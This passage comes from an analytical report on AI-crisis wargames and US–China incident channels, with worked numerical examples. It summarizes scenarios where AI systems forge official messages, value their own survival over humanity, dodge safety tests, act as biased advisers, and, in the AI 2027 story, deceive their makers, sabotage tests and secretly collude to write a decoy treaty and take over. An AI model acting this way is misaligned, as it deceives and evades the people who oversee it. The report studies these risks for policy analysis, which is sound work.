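In one of the four runs, players pointed out that an AI agent that had spread as far as the one in turn 2 would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, which is a problem for any plan that relies on communication. They concluded that the United States would need secure ways to communicate that didn't depend on the usual networks. They were talking about coordination in general, with companies, foreign partners and civil society. Smith and colleagues don't say that the players applied the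 point to Beijing, though it plainly matters there too.

Losing the line would be less dangerous than having the agent listen in, because both sides would know the line was dead. If the agent could listen, the two governments would be telling it which data centers they planned to isolate and when. Worse still, the agent might alter or invent messages. If it could imitate an American official well enough, Beijing might act on a false warning. Once Chinese officials knew this was possible, they would have reason to doubt genuine warnings as well.

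This adds a difficulty to the problem of cheap talk, because the recipient must work out who sent a message before judging whether the sender is honest. Even a government with a good reputation would struggle to be believed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that Chinese officials think an offer of cooperation is sincere with probability 0.8 if it really comes from Washington. If there is a 30% chance that the AI wrote the message, the probability that it is a sincere American offer falls to 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

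Governments would have to put remedies in place before a crisis. They could exchange codes in person for checking who sent a message, or keep equipment that never connects to public networks. They could also agree to confirm any drastic request through their embassies, though this would take some time. Whether such a link would survive depends on how it works, and the players' warning is only an informed guess about an imaginary AI. Still, it suggests that an incident channel running over ordinary phones and email would be least reliable in the emergency the Robot Insurgency players wanted it for. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) discussed the American announcement of an AI incident line with China in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American nonprofit whose CATALINK project aims to prevent or contain conflict by building a resilient global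 communications system.

### When the danger was China getting ahead

In Robot Insurgency, the United States and China have a common enemy, at least by turn 2. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, China is the competitor, and players disagreed about whether to seek an understanding with Beijing. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs. In turn 1, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on a program to build AGI within 12 months. In turn 2, a leading American company says it has crossed a performance threshold that it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support.

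Players who worried most about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an entente, or broad understanding, with China. Players who worried more about falling behind recommended slowing China's progress or speeding up America's. Both groups saw the same intelligence but disagreed about how dangerous AGI was and how long its first owner would keep an advantage. Players who expected a lasting advantage took more seriously options that might destabilize relations with China.

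This disagreement is about C_s, the loss from waiting on a rival who is only stalling, in the calculation at the beginning of this report. A player who thinks the first AGI will settle the contest for good sets C_s so high that no ordinary message from Beijing can justify waiting. Such players also favored a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's usual procedures, which would leave less time for talks and for the officials who usually conduct them.

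The scenario also makes it hard to know how to interpret a message from China. Players had to decide whether the Chinese timetable was realistic and whether the American company's claim was true, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims itself. If a Chinese leader called to say that the program was peaceful or years from success, no one in Washington could confirm it. And if Washington knew of the program only through its spies, raising it in a call might reveal how it found out. That problem would not arise if China had made the program public, as it does in Girven's brief description of the scenario.

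Players who wanted an entente thought of it as a sacrifice for safety. But by turn 2 the American company may be ahead, and Chinese officials might see an offer to talk as an attempt by a country that had just reached AGI to get its rival to stop. To make the offer believable, Washington would probably have to slow down the company or give up something else of value, which is what the players who opposed an entente objected to. Predd and colleagues describe players who would accept such a loss, but their players never had to negotiate the terms.

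The two scenarios suggest that American players try to reach Beijing when they are sure that both countries face the same danger. Avin and colleagues saw something similar in early games of Intelligence Rising, where a common threat made agreement easier. The two scenarios had different players and posed different problems, which weakens the comparison, but the contrast is large. If the pattern holds, leaders may not set up a channel when they need one, because they may disagree about whether the danger is shared, as the players in Two Moonshots did about AI.

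Another exercise in the series complicates the pattern. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions with 119 participants. In the scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI system helped to create, it causes a pandemic, and several governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. Shenk and colleagues highlight the need for surveillance for new diseases, monitoring of the spread of weapons, and stronger intelligence and counterintelligence. Their main findings don't include a way of talking to other countries, even though a pandemic threatens everyone and a government would want to explain an accidental release quickly through an incident channel. The danger may have looked less like a shared problem because the rivals wanted the same weapon.

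European officials also raised the issue of slow diplomacy. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes three Day After exercises that RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute, ran for officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers while criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed AI model, to launch large-scale cyberattacks. In turn 2, a competitor released a model with similar abilities and few safeguards, which others could run themselves, so the ministers could no longer control the problem by pressuring one company.

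The players debated whether to share information about the threat only with a few trusted countries or more widely, including with potential adversaries. They found negotiations too slow during the crisis and wanted international arrangements that governments could activate quickly. This supports the American players' complaint about timing, from people with a different government and a different view of Washington and Beijing. The players from outside the US also spent time debating what they were facing because nobody had agreed when an AI incident becomes a national crisis. An incident channel would need such a threshold too, so that a duty officer knows which events to report to a rival.

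### An exercise with Chinese players

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in which some players did represent the Chinese government. Others represented other foreign actors or American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department. The institute held the exercise in Washington on April 8, 2025, alongside a symposium at Johns Hopkins University. Players began with ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of a system. They later faced signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure, and the possibility that China had discovered AGI.

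The American and Chinese players could in principle have contacted each other, which RAND's format doesn't allow. The institute's account focuses on how participants checked intelligence, coordinated between agencies and chose a proportionate response. It describes no exchange between the two governments and gives no outcome, so it can't show whether a message would have calmed anyone. One participant, Peter Huang, came away with the impression that no plan existed for any of the contingencies and doubted that anyone could write one covering them all.

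If the laboratory in this scenario were American, officials in Washington would have to decide whether to report a possible loss of control to Beijing before they were sure of it. The Robot Insurgency players largely avoided this question because their AI agents had no known owner. An early warning would give China time to protect its networks, but it would also reveal that the United States was distracted, just when China might have AGI of its own. Officials would later be in a much stronger position to convince China that the incident was an accident if they had sent the warning before any damage reached Chinese territory.

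## Deals between leaders, and AI advisers, in the AI Futures Project's exercises

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts the development of AI, runs a multi-team game in which the two governments can bargain and one player acts as the AI itself. The group is best known for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a fictional month-by-month forecast of an American–Chinese race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every kind of thinking. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and one in which the leading American company slows down. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the plot, according to its introduction. Later games used the story's pace of progress, so the games and the story are not independent evidence for each other.

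### How a session runs

Steven Adler, an AI researcher, described a session with about a dozen people, in which two players acted as the president and his chief of staff and another represented the entire AI safety community. Other sessions include players for China, Europe and the leading AI companies. A facilitator from the project guides the game in 30-minute rounds, each covering a few months in the scenario. Some sessions take six hours or more.

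Adler played the AI. He first rolled dice to determine its values, because the project's researchers think nobody yet knows how to make an AI want what its makers intend. He got an AI that wasn't evil but would choose its own survival over the good of humanity. Other rolls can produce an AI that shares human aims, or one with both good and bad goals. In Intelligence Rising, a dice roll at the end determines whether a system is safe, but in this exercise a player pursues the AI's goals throughout the game.

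### Two proposals for a pause

One player has published recollections of two sessions in which different governments wanted to stop AI development. In the first, the American government was more competent and much more worried about AI than the player expects it to be in reality. It proposed an international agreement to pause AI development for as long as possible. China made a counterproposal, but even China's economic partners, such as Brazil, were too afraid of opposing Washington to support it. The pause went ahead, and the humans won easily.

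In the second session, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the competent and worried one, and it considered both human extinction and American dominance in AI unacceptable. The other players acted as they expected their real counterparts to. China wanted a pause, but the United States had little reason to accept one, and the AIs won easily.

The player explains that the two countries had very different prospects without a deal. The United States had far more computing power and international influence, so it could expect to win the race if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover. China expected to lose, so it would take almost any agreement that gave it a share of the future. Nothing in the account suggests that Beijing had trouble getting its proposal to Washington, and better communication between the leaders would not have changed what either side stood to gain.

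This account is one player's memory of two games. The player wrote under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they learn but not reveal who said it, and would not disclose which role they had played. Someone on the Chinese team might remember the American position as hopelessly strong. The games also differed in more than who made the proposal. The stronger country feared AI in the first game but not in the second, and the AI's goals may have differed too, since the AI player draws new ones each time.

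### Refusing an offer without doubting it

Fearon's argument about cheap talk explains why a government might disbelieve an offer. In Optimal China, however, the American players could have refused the offer even if they had fully believed it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two countries are competing for a prize worth 1, and that the United States has a 90% chance of winning it if both race. If an AI takes over, both countries get nothing. When American leaders put the chance of a takeover at t, racing is worth

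0.9 × (1 − t)

to them. If they see no danger at all, t is 0, and they will refuse any deal that gives them less than 90% of the prize. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance of a takeover at 50%. Racing is then worth only 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 to them, so a deal that gave China between 5% and 10% would suit both governments.

The scenario had ruled out such a deal by making American dominance unacceptable to China. If Beijing insists on at least 30%, the two demands add up to more than 100% and no bargain is possible. The player concluded that China had nothing to offer an American government that was ahead and unwilling to compromise, though it might be more accurate to say that China could offer only to accept the American dominance it was playing to prevent.

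The result changes if the American government is frightened: with t at 0.5, racing is worth 0.45 to it, and China could get as much as 55% of the prize. The Americans will accept 70%, leaving Beijing its 30%, once t reaches about 0.22. In this model, the most useful thing China could send Washington is evidence that American AI systems are dangerous. But a country that is losing the race would give that warning whether or not it was true, so the problem of cheap talk returns. The model is also too optimistic because it assumes that both sides will keep the deal.

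### Pressing earlier and harder

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the first author of *AI 2027*, thought China's team could have been bolder. He agreed that its position was rough, but wanted to replay the game to see whether China could win by pushing aggressively for a deal early. The scenario starts only about nine months before superintelligence, which leaves China little time.

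By the same numbers, an earlier approach might help if the American lead is less certain then. If the United States has a 70% chance of winning, it can accept 70% of the prize even if it sees no danger from AI, and China gets exactly its 30%. A threat to the American lead, such as one against the Taiwanese factories that make most of the advanced chips, would work similarly but could also lead to war. In Optimal China, conventional missiles destroyed data centers and with them much of the world's computing power. Taiwan's monthly output then made up a larger share of what remained, so the island became more valuable to fight over, and the AIs still won.

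Kokotajlo has proposed that the leading country move first. The AI Futures Project has since published a plan for a verified agreement between the United States and China to slow down, and by July 2026 he thought the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Such a restriction would be a credible signal, since a government that meant to race would not want to hold its own companies back. He also expected much more contact than a hotline allows, and imagined hundreds of officials on each side calling one another constantly, as American and Soviet staffs did during the Second World War, when the Soviets were also spying on the American atomic bomb project.

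The plan relies little on trust, because each country could destroy the other's new data centers if the deal collapsed, either with remote switches or by attacking them in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. The plan gives a 5–20% chance that anything like it will happen. The easy victory in the American-led game is weak evidence that the plan would work, because the project that designed the game has members who favor such a deal.

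A signed agreement can also fail. Sentient Futures, an organization concerned with the welfare of animals and other sentient beings, adapted the exercise for 19 leaders of the animal movement in Warsaw in September 2025. In its *AGI × Animals Wargame*, the United States and China agreed to pause AI development, but the agreement soon collapsed. The United States tightened its controls on chip exports, China made a deal with the European Union for chip components, and by the last turn the world was close to war. All the organization's runs ended in escalation between the two countries. The organizers don't explain why the pause failed, and most of the players had come to test strategies for helping animals. Still, the European deal suggests that China's isolation in the American-led pause game depended partly on who was playing the third countries.

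An agreement can also come too late for reasons unrelated to bargaining. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* includes a player's recollection of another game, in which an AI openly went rogue in front of a room of AI thinkers and current and former officials. Governments cooperated to shut it down by unplugging the servers, but this took a few months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere. The players judged that they had lost. An incident channel might have saved some of those months if the governments spent them working out what had happened, but not if they spent them finding servers.

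### What an AI adviser does to a message

The player who wrote about the two pause games also found that everyone of strategic importance needed AI advisers once AI became capable enough. The AIs used any conflict between people to advance their own goals. They could in effect take over the world by persuasion fairly early in a game, when they were very persuasive but not yet superhuman. In Optimal China, the American companies' safety tests missed the danger because they mainly looked for flagrant misbehavior, which the AI avoided.

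How persuasive an AI is in such a game depends largely on the people running and playing it. Adler pointed out that a real superintelligence would make better plans than his, and the other player was unsure that real systems would be as persuasive as the ones in the exercises. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a later scenario with the same timeline as *AI 2027*, assumes that AI's ability to persuade and manipulate plays a larger role.

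A leader who consulted several AI advisers might be consulting copies of one system. In Optimal China, a single company's AIs began as about a fifth of the world's AI population and at one point made up more than half. Five groups of AIs controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power and access to powerful people.

None of these accounts describes a call or letter between the players acting as the president and China's leader, so how AI advisers would affect such a message can only be inferred. AI might help one leader draft it and help the other interpret it. An adviser that benefited from conflict could emphasize the hostile reading of an ambiguous sentence, or recommend waiting a day before answering, without having to forge anything.

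Costly signals would suffer as well, because a leader usually learns about them from advisers. In the earlier illustration, a verified pause raised American officials' belief in Beijing's sincerity from 0.5 to 0.83, and they needed 0.75 to hold off an attack. Stallers carried out such a pause only 20% of the time. Now suppose an AI does the checking, and there is a 30% chance that it will report a genuine pause whatever it finds, perhaps because it wants the Chinese program to continue. A staller then gets a favorable report with probability

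0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.44,

and the officials' belief rises only to 1 / 1.44, or about 0.69, so they attack. A one-in-six chance that the adviser is biased in this way is enough to bring their belief down to the threshold of 0.75. The Chinese government may have paused exactly as it promised, at full cost to itself, and still not be believed.

Speed is another difficulty. In RAND's *AI as Strategist*, the author had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini respond to each other's moves in strategy scenarios, and worried that such contests could become a continuous exchange too fast for human decision-makers to take part in. If that happened, AI advisers might already have exchanged many moves by the time two presidents spoke. The author calls the evidence anecdotal, and experiments in which AI models play the leaders give a better test.

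### When the AIs negotiate with each other

*AI 2027* contains several offers from Beijing, which fail for different reasons. In August 2027, China approaches American diplomats about an arms control treaty, but nothing comes of it. In the ending where the race continues, China is three months behind by November, and its leader offers unprecedented concessions for a pause because Chinese safety researchers have frightened him about AI whose goals differ from its makers'. Most Americans favor negotiating, but the leaders of the top American company ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees. As in Optimal China, the Americans can reject the offer without thinking it is a trick.

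In the other ending, the American slowdown lets China catch up in ability, though the United States has five times the computing power. Diplomats discuss a joint pause, a shared research project and an international regulator. They reach no agreement because neither government wants to appear to be giving in, and neither is convinced that the available technology would detect the other's cheating.

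By June 2028, both delegations bring their AIs to a summit. Some Americans wear earpieces connected to Safer-4, and the Chinese use laptops connected to DeepCent-2. The AIs steer the talks on both sides. American diplomats warn, correctly, that DeepCent-2 is deceiving its makers, and offer to prove it if China hands over the model. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse. They agree to run American-designed tests on their own computers, using older models, and the tests show nothing wrong. The Americans suggest that DeepCent-2 sabotaged them, and the conversation gets no further.

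A month later DeepCent-2 secretly contacts Safer-4 and offers to betray China. The contact resembles a back channel, except that the Chinese government doesn't know about it. The two AIs divide the resources of space between them and write a decoy treaty for the public. They don't trust each other, so they agree to design a new AI whose first priority is to enforce the deal, along with chips that can run nothing else. Both countries then replace their chips at the same pace, so that neither gains by backing out halfway. The AIs succeed where the human diplomats failed because they have a way to prevent defection. Two years later, China's AI helps overthrow the Chinese government.

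The AIs also make a deal in the ending where the race continues, but in that ending neither country's system is loyal. Each convinces its own military that the other side is building terrifying weapons. After a huge arms buildup, the AIs propose a peace treaty that serves only themselves, and most of humanity dies the following year.

Kokotajlo and colleagues call much of their story guesswork, and it can't show that real AIs would bargain this way. In the story, American officials give Beijing a true warning through an open channel, and it has no effect. Safer-4 tells the White House everything about its dealings with DeepCent-2, but the only evidence is Safer-4's reading of hints that DeepCent-2 hid in public writing, and Beijing doesn't trust Safer-4. In a note, Kokotajlo and colleagues consider whether the officials could prove their honesty by repeating the warning under an AI lie detector.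 Beijing would not trust an American detector, and DeepCent-2 might have rigged a Chinese one to make truthful Americans look like liars.

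## Talking as one option in Taiwan Strait wargames with military AI

The American diplomats at the summit in *AI 2027* can't prove something true they know about a Chinese AI. A government whose own AI weapon has killed foreign sailors by mistake would have similar trouble proving that it was a mistake. Researchers at Stanford's Hoover Institution put players in that position in a wargame about the Taiwan Strait. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso et al., 2024) compares the choices of 214 national security experts, who played the game in 48 teams, with those of language models given the same roles.

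### Two moves and a misfire

The game is one-sided and set in 2026. Each team plays the deputies who advise the president through the National Security Council, such as the deputy secretaries of state and defense. Washington has promised Taiwan new missiles, China has rehearsed an invasion, and an American carrier group has arrived near the strait. Chinese maritime militia boats crowd the group and fire on a helicopter flying to a damaged destroyer. The American crews can't keep up with the threats, and their commander asks to turn on a new AI system that links the ships' defenses and can pick targets and fire by itself.

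In move one, the team recommends orders for the carrier group and describes how it wants the crisis to end. The president's priorities are, in order, to protect American lives, limit damage to the ships, and avoid escalation. The researchers randomly varied whether teams were told that the AI system had judged threats correctly 70–85% or 95–99% of the time in tests, and whether the crew had basic or extensive training on it.

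Move two begins three days and hundreds of incidents later. The president has turned the system on regardless of what the team recommended, and it has opened fire on the militia boats and caused many Chinese casualties. The researchers told every team that the weapon had not performed as intended. They also randomly assigned each team one of two versions of China's behavior. In one version, Beijing claims the seas around Taiwan as its internal waters, and American spies report a secret speech in which Xi Jinping says the time is ripe for reunification. In the other, China's foreign ministry condemns the shooting but calls for calm, and the militia boats withdraw from around the carrier group.

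The table lists the options in each move, sorted as Lamparth and colleagues sorted them. Players could choose as many as they liked.

| | Counted as aggressive | Counted as de-escalatory |
|---|---|---|
| Move one | Fire at nearby Chinese vessels; let the AI choose targets and fire; let the AI choose targets and a human fire; let a human do both | Hold fire unless fired upon; hold fire without the president's approval; hold fire at all costs |
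| Move two | Military action to deter, attack or defend; activate the civilian reserve or draft; surge defense production; economic punishment; special operations; information operations; foreign intelligence; domestic intelligence; cyber operations | Diplomacy; economic incentives |

No option in move one involves talking to anyone. In move two, "diplomacy" could mean a call between presidents, a note through an embassy or a speech at the United Nations. The Hoover Institution's *U.S.‐PRC Crisis Simulation*, the slides that brief players before move one, says they can use all of America's diplomatic capabilities but mentions no hotline or other direct line to Beijing. Teams that wanted one had to come up with the idea themselves and write it into their plans.

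### How many teams wanted to talk?

Lamparth and colleagues don't report how many human teams chose diplomacy, though someone could count the choices in their public data. They published samples of the models' discussions but none of the human ones. They do report an aggressiveness score, the number of aggressive choices minus the number of de-escalatory ones, but it shows little about whether teams chose to talk. A cautious team that picked diplomacy, deterrence and foreign intelligence in move two would score as aggressive, because two of those choices count as aggressive and only one as de-escalatory.

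The same problem affects their finding that 94% of the human teams that were aggressive in move one stayed aggressive in move two, while 65% of the teams that de-escalated in move one became aggressive in move two. Some of that 65% may have been eager to contact Beijing while also putting forces on alert.

The accuracy of the AI and the training of its crew had no significant effect on the human teams, but China's posture did. Varying that posture is the closest the experiment comes to testing a message from the other side. However, Beijing calls for calm in the same version in which its boats leave, so it is unclear whether players responded to the words or the withdrawal. The sample is also small. If half the 48 teams faced each version, a rise from 50% to 75% in the share choosing diplomacy would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

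The script also prevents anyone from learning whether talking would have helped. A team that ordered the ships not to fire under any circumstances in move one gets the same shooting in move two as a team that let the AI fire freely, and the game ends after move two. If a team had proposed a call to Beijing, however persuasive, no Chinese player or scripted reply would have answered it.

### Language models in the same seats

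Lamparth and colleagues gave the briefing to three OpenAI models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and had each simulate a whole team's discussion before choosing actions. They ran 80 simulated games for each setup, with player backgrounds based on those of the first 107 human participants. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the human teams did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

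All three models were more inclined than people to hold fire unless fired upon, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets while a human fired. In move two, all three favored a surge in defense production. GPT-3.5 was the most confrontational, and it became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels when its instructions included the president's priorities, one of which was to avoid escalation. The researchers do not name diplomacy among the actions on which the models differed significantly from one another, or among the models' differences from human teams.

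The models' conversations are another reason to be careful about interpreting their choices of diplomacy. Each simulated official usually spoke once and agreed with the others. Describing every player as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the results. Longer conversations led the models to choose more actions in total, so a model may have picked diplomacy only because it was picking many actions. In one GPT-4 discussion, the chair mentions an immediate need for diplomatic channels, the intelligence official wants to watch for signs that China has misread the American posture, and the State Department official suggests a public statement. Nobody in the published part of that discussion proposes communicating directly with Beijing.

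These models are several generations old. The results show how those three models behaved, and probably little about what current ones would do.

### When China's AI fired

In autumn 2025, Hoover ran a version with players on the Chinese side. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, an article for the news site Vox, Keating (2026) describes playing it in Washington with political staffers and China specialists. They played vice chairs of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The naval commander asked to turn on a similar AI system, which had been right 95% of the time in tests but had never been used in combat. The group agreed, on condition that a human give the final order to fire.

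A few days later the system malfunctioned and fired on an American ship anyway, killing a number of Americans. American politicians called for revenge, American ships began patrolling with Taiwan's navy, and Chinese intelligence thought Washington was close to a formal alliance with Taiwan. Every group in the game had kept a human in control of firing, and none changed that as the crisis worsened.

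Keating doesn't mention anyone proposing an apology, an explanation or a call to Washington. That is weak evidence about what the players discussed, because the rules barred him from quoting them and his article is mainly about escalation. Still, it is striking that his account moves directly from the malfunction to the threat of war. The players could have told the Americans something true and useful, that they had required a human order and nobody had given one.

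### A live opponent who preferred the threats

*Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes a December 2023 exercise in which the National Security Institute at George Mason University used the Hoover scenario. In the exercise, an American destroyer breaks down near the Taiwan Strait and Chinese vessels surround it. Nine people with national security experience acted as one council of deputies, and GPT-4 played all nine seats on another. The institute added members of its staff to play China, and they responded separately to each council over three turns.

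In the first turn, the GPT-4 council asked for high-level talks with Chinese counterparts and for open channels to prevent misunderstandings. It later called for more diplomatic pressure and for condemnation of China's actions, but never told China what would happen if it continued. The human council used the State Department mainly to deliver warnings. It said the US Navy would escort merchant ships through the strait if China kept blocking trade, and that an attack on American forces, including satellites, would be an act of war. It also said that taking the small islands of Kinmen and Matsu would be a significant escalation, and that the United States would defend Taiwan's main island by force.

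China backed down against the human council and pulled its forces away from the islands. Against GPT-4's council, it invaded the islands and kept up its blockade to prepare for an attack on Taiwan. In the debriefing, the China players said they had judged the human council more willing to fight than GPT-4's. GPT-4 recommended heightened readiness on the last turn, after the China team had already decided what to do.

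This is the only one of these four exercises in which a rival received a message, formed a belief about it and acted on that belief. GPT-4's requests for talks were cheap talk, and the China team read them as a sign that Washington would not fight, which encouraged an attack. Fearon described a different failure, in which a rival learns nothing from a message.

The human council backed its warnings with sweeping sanctions, a cyberattack on Chinese jamming equipment and preparations to escort ships, so the exercise can't show that threats work better than offers to talk, all else being equal. It was also a single game, with Americans playing China. Jaffer and Jones acknowledge that the China team was not fully separated from the human council and was exposed to some of its conversations. The team may have learned how serious the council was by overhearing it, so its reaction is a poor guide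 to how Beijing would read a diplomatic note.

The human council had privately decided that it couldn't defend the two small islands, but China spared them anyway. Jaffer and Jones think the council's focus on Taiwan itself may even have made it look readier for war. The warning about the islands worked, perhaps because Washington never said whether it would fight for them.

At the end of the game with the human council, Chinese defense officials re-established communications with their American counterparts, so the two militaries must have stopped talking at some point. The channel reopened because the crisis was easing, after China had decided to back down. An analyst who recorded only whether the two sides were in contact when the crisis ended could easily mistake that contact for a cause of the easing.

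### Players who wanted contact with a scripted rival

In early 2023, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, ran two tabletop exercises to study how uncertainty about a rival's AI affects a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the exercises, which had 29 players, all with at least ten years of national security experience. They ran Green State, which had promised to defend a small ally against Purple State, a nuclear power. All the countries were fictional. The players didn't know that the organizers had scripted Purple to escalate whatever Green did. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, and the other learned only that Purple had some.

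In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24, which had six each of diplomatic, informational, military and economic measures. Choosing a diplomatic measure meant giving up another option, unlike in the Hoover game. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly overall, and more than 60% of players in each group combined several kinds of measure.

Players who knew which AI systems Purple had wanted to communicate directly and have diplomats pass clear messages to Purple's human leaders. They disagreed about whether to call publicly for restraint or warn Purple's elites privately, for instance through third parties. The group that didn't know wanted more diplomatic outreach, direct and indirect, to find out what Purple's AI could do and how Purple used it. Both groups also wanted to send more surveillance aircraft and sensors to the region, but worried that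 Purple's automated warning systems might misidentify them as the start of an attack. Players in the first group thought direct communication would help reduce that danger.

Beyond general reassurance, a government could use a channel to tell its rival that the extra planes are only watching, which the rival could partly check by seeing what they do. But the players never sent such a message, and Purple couldn't have changed course if they had. By the third round, Purple had struck Green's satellites and airfields. The players who knew Purple's AI capabilities chose limited strikes, partly to leave both Purple's leaders and its algorithms a way out. The other group chose harder strikes, hoping to force an end to the fighting. Some players had warned that attacking Purple's communications could leave its AI systems working from outdated information and giving worse advice.

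On April 27, 2024, students at the College of William & Mary tested *Ba's Maze*, a game in which a fight over fishing boats grows into a nuclear confrontation between the United States and China. People played both governments, but Valle, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *After-Action Report* that the teams had no time to interact in person or online, so the structure "did not allow diplomacy". They also mention attempts at bilateral communication that had little effect on the outcome, but don't say what anyone tried to send. Given the schedule, those attempts can't show whether Beijing would have listened.

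The organizers could hear both teams and introduced new events to push them toward escalation when they chose restraint. The game had no AI tool, although the players had been told to expect one. Even so, the belief that China had an advanced AI strongly influenced the American team. Valle and colleagues plan to include time for diplomacy in later versions.

### Proving that it was an accident

Three of these games contain a shooting that a government might want to disown. In the two Hoover versions, the AI fires. In Ba's Maze, a local Chinese commander decides to use force and sinks an American ship, after the organizers steered the Chinese team toward escalation. The next Chinese message in the record is a formal demand that the United States remove its forces from strategic locations. Valle and colleagues record no attempt to blame the commander, and some of the Chinese players doubted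 that their side had struck first.

An American claim that the weapon fired without orders would give Beijing little reason to believe it, because a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same. In the Hoover game, the organizers tell the American players as a fact that the weapon malfunctioned. Beijing would have only the American statement and the dead fishermen to judge by. The statement would also be only partly true, since the president had authorized the system. Chinese officials could accept that the shooting was a mistake and still hold him responsible.

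A broken-down ship is different, because the rival can see that it isn't moving. Nothing visible from outside distinguishes a malfunction from an order.

Keeping a human in control, as all of Keating's fellow players did, makes accidents rarer and, for the same reason, harder to believe in. Suppose a fleet has 300 close encounters in three days and its AI wrongly sees an attack in 5% of them, so that a human operator has to reject 15 false alarms. If the operator wrongly approves 5% of false alarms, the chance of at least one mistaken shooting is

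1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.05)³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53.

With a much more careful operator, who approves only one false alarm in a thousand, the chance is about 0.015. Now suppose the rival had thought a deliberate attack 5% likely beforehand. After a shooting, it should put the probability that the attack was deliberate at

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.53) ≈ 0.09

if it believes the operator is careless, and at about 0.78 if it believes the operator is careful. These are invented numbers, but the effect holds for any others: the better a government's safeguards seem, the more a shooting looks like an order. To be believed, a navy might have to convince its rival that its safeguards are poor, which would be embarrassing and could invite the rival to exploit them.

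The weapon's own records could help, but like the Chinese network records in the Robot Insurgency example, they would expose secrets, in this case how the system identifies targets, and the rival might suspect a forgery. The American side in the Hoover game could switch off the AI, giving up the 25–30% increase in combat effectiveness that the system provides when it runs by itself, but Beijing can't see a software setting. Beijing could see the carrier group leave, but that would also weaken the defense of Taiwan. A government can put a rogue commander on trial, but if a machine was responsible, it would have to punish the officials who put the machine on the ship, who may include the leader making the call.

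Using automation as a threat makes this worse. Keating describes a thought experiment by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, who imagined President Kennedy enforcing the 1962 blockade of Cuba with a system programmed to fire on any Soviet ship that tried to cross it. The threat would have been more convincing if the Soviets believed the system would fire without further orders. But once Kennedy had told them it would, he would have had great difficulty persuading them that a particular shot was a mistake.

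Mistakes can also happen before any weapon is used. In *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, Biddle (2026) describes a case, first reported by CNN, in which a false AI-generated intelligence report led the US military to prepare to intercept a Chinese ship.

An exercise run by Hoover and the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, suggests that the explanation could be prepared in advance. Its players faced a South China Sea crisis in which both countries used large numbers of drones and uncrewed vessels. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) reports that they concluded the United States and its allies should publish safety rules for such systems and follow them even if China refuses to. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander who organized the game, argued that the United States would give up little by doing so,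 since its vehicles would probably behave that way anyway.

Shugart's aim was to prevent accidents, but public rules might also help explain one. If Chinese crews had watched American drones keep their distance in thousands of encounters, a sudden collision would look more like a fault than a change of policy. China would have little reason to believe the rules without a record of the United States obeying them. That record would take years to build, and it would help less with a weapon that, like the one in the Hoover game, nobody has used in a crisis before.

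## Messages between AI models that play the leaders

Published safety rules might make an accident easier to believe. A navy could test this by comparing many simulated crises with such rules to many without them. Officials don't have time to play that many games, but researchers can run them with language models. When models play both leaders, researchers can also have each one write out its private reasoning and compare that with the messages it sent its rival. The written reasoning may not be the real cause of a model's choice, but human players rarely leave any such record.

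In an early example, Rivera and colleagues' 2024 study, language models ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, sometimes to nuclear weapons. Newer studies record more of what the two sides tell each other. In the Hoover comparison of experts and models, by contrast, the rival followed a script.

### Announcements and actions in simulated nuclear crises

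In *AI Arms and Influence*, a King's College London study, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, 329 turns in total.

In each turn, a model assesses the situation and the rival's honesty, then predicts the rival's next move. It announces what it intends to do, with a conditional threat or promise and a public statement. It then chooses one of 30 actions, which range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's cities and don't have to match the announcement. Both sides move at once, and neither sees the other's announcement until the next turn. An announcement therefore can't influence the rival's move in the same turn, whereas a telephone call might. It mainly helps the rival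 judge the sender's honesty later, because each model sees the other's announcements and actions from the last five turns, and serious nuclear deceptions for longer.

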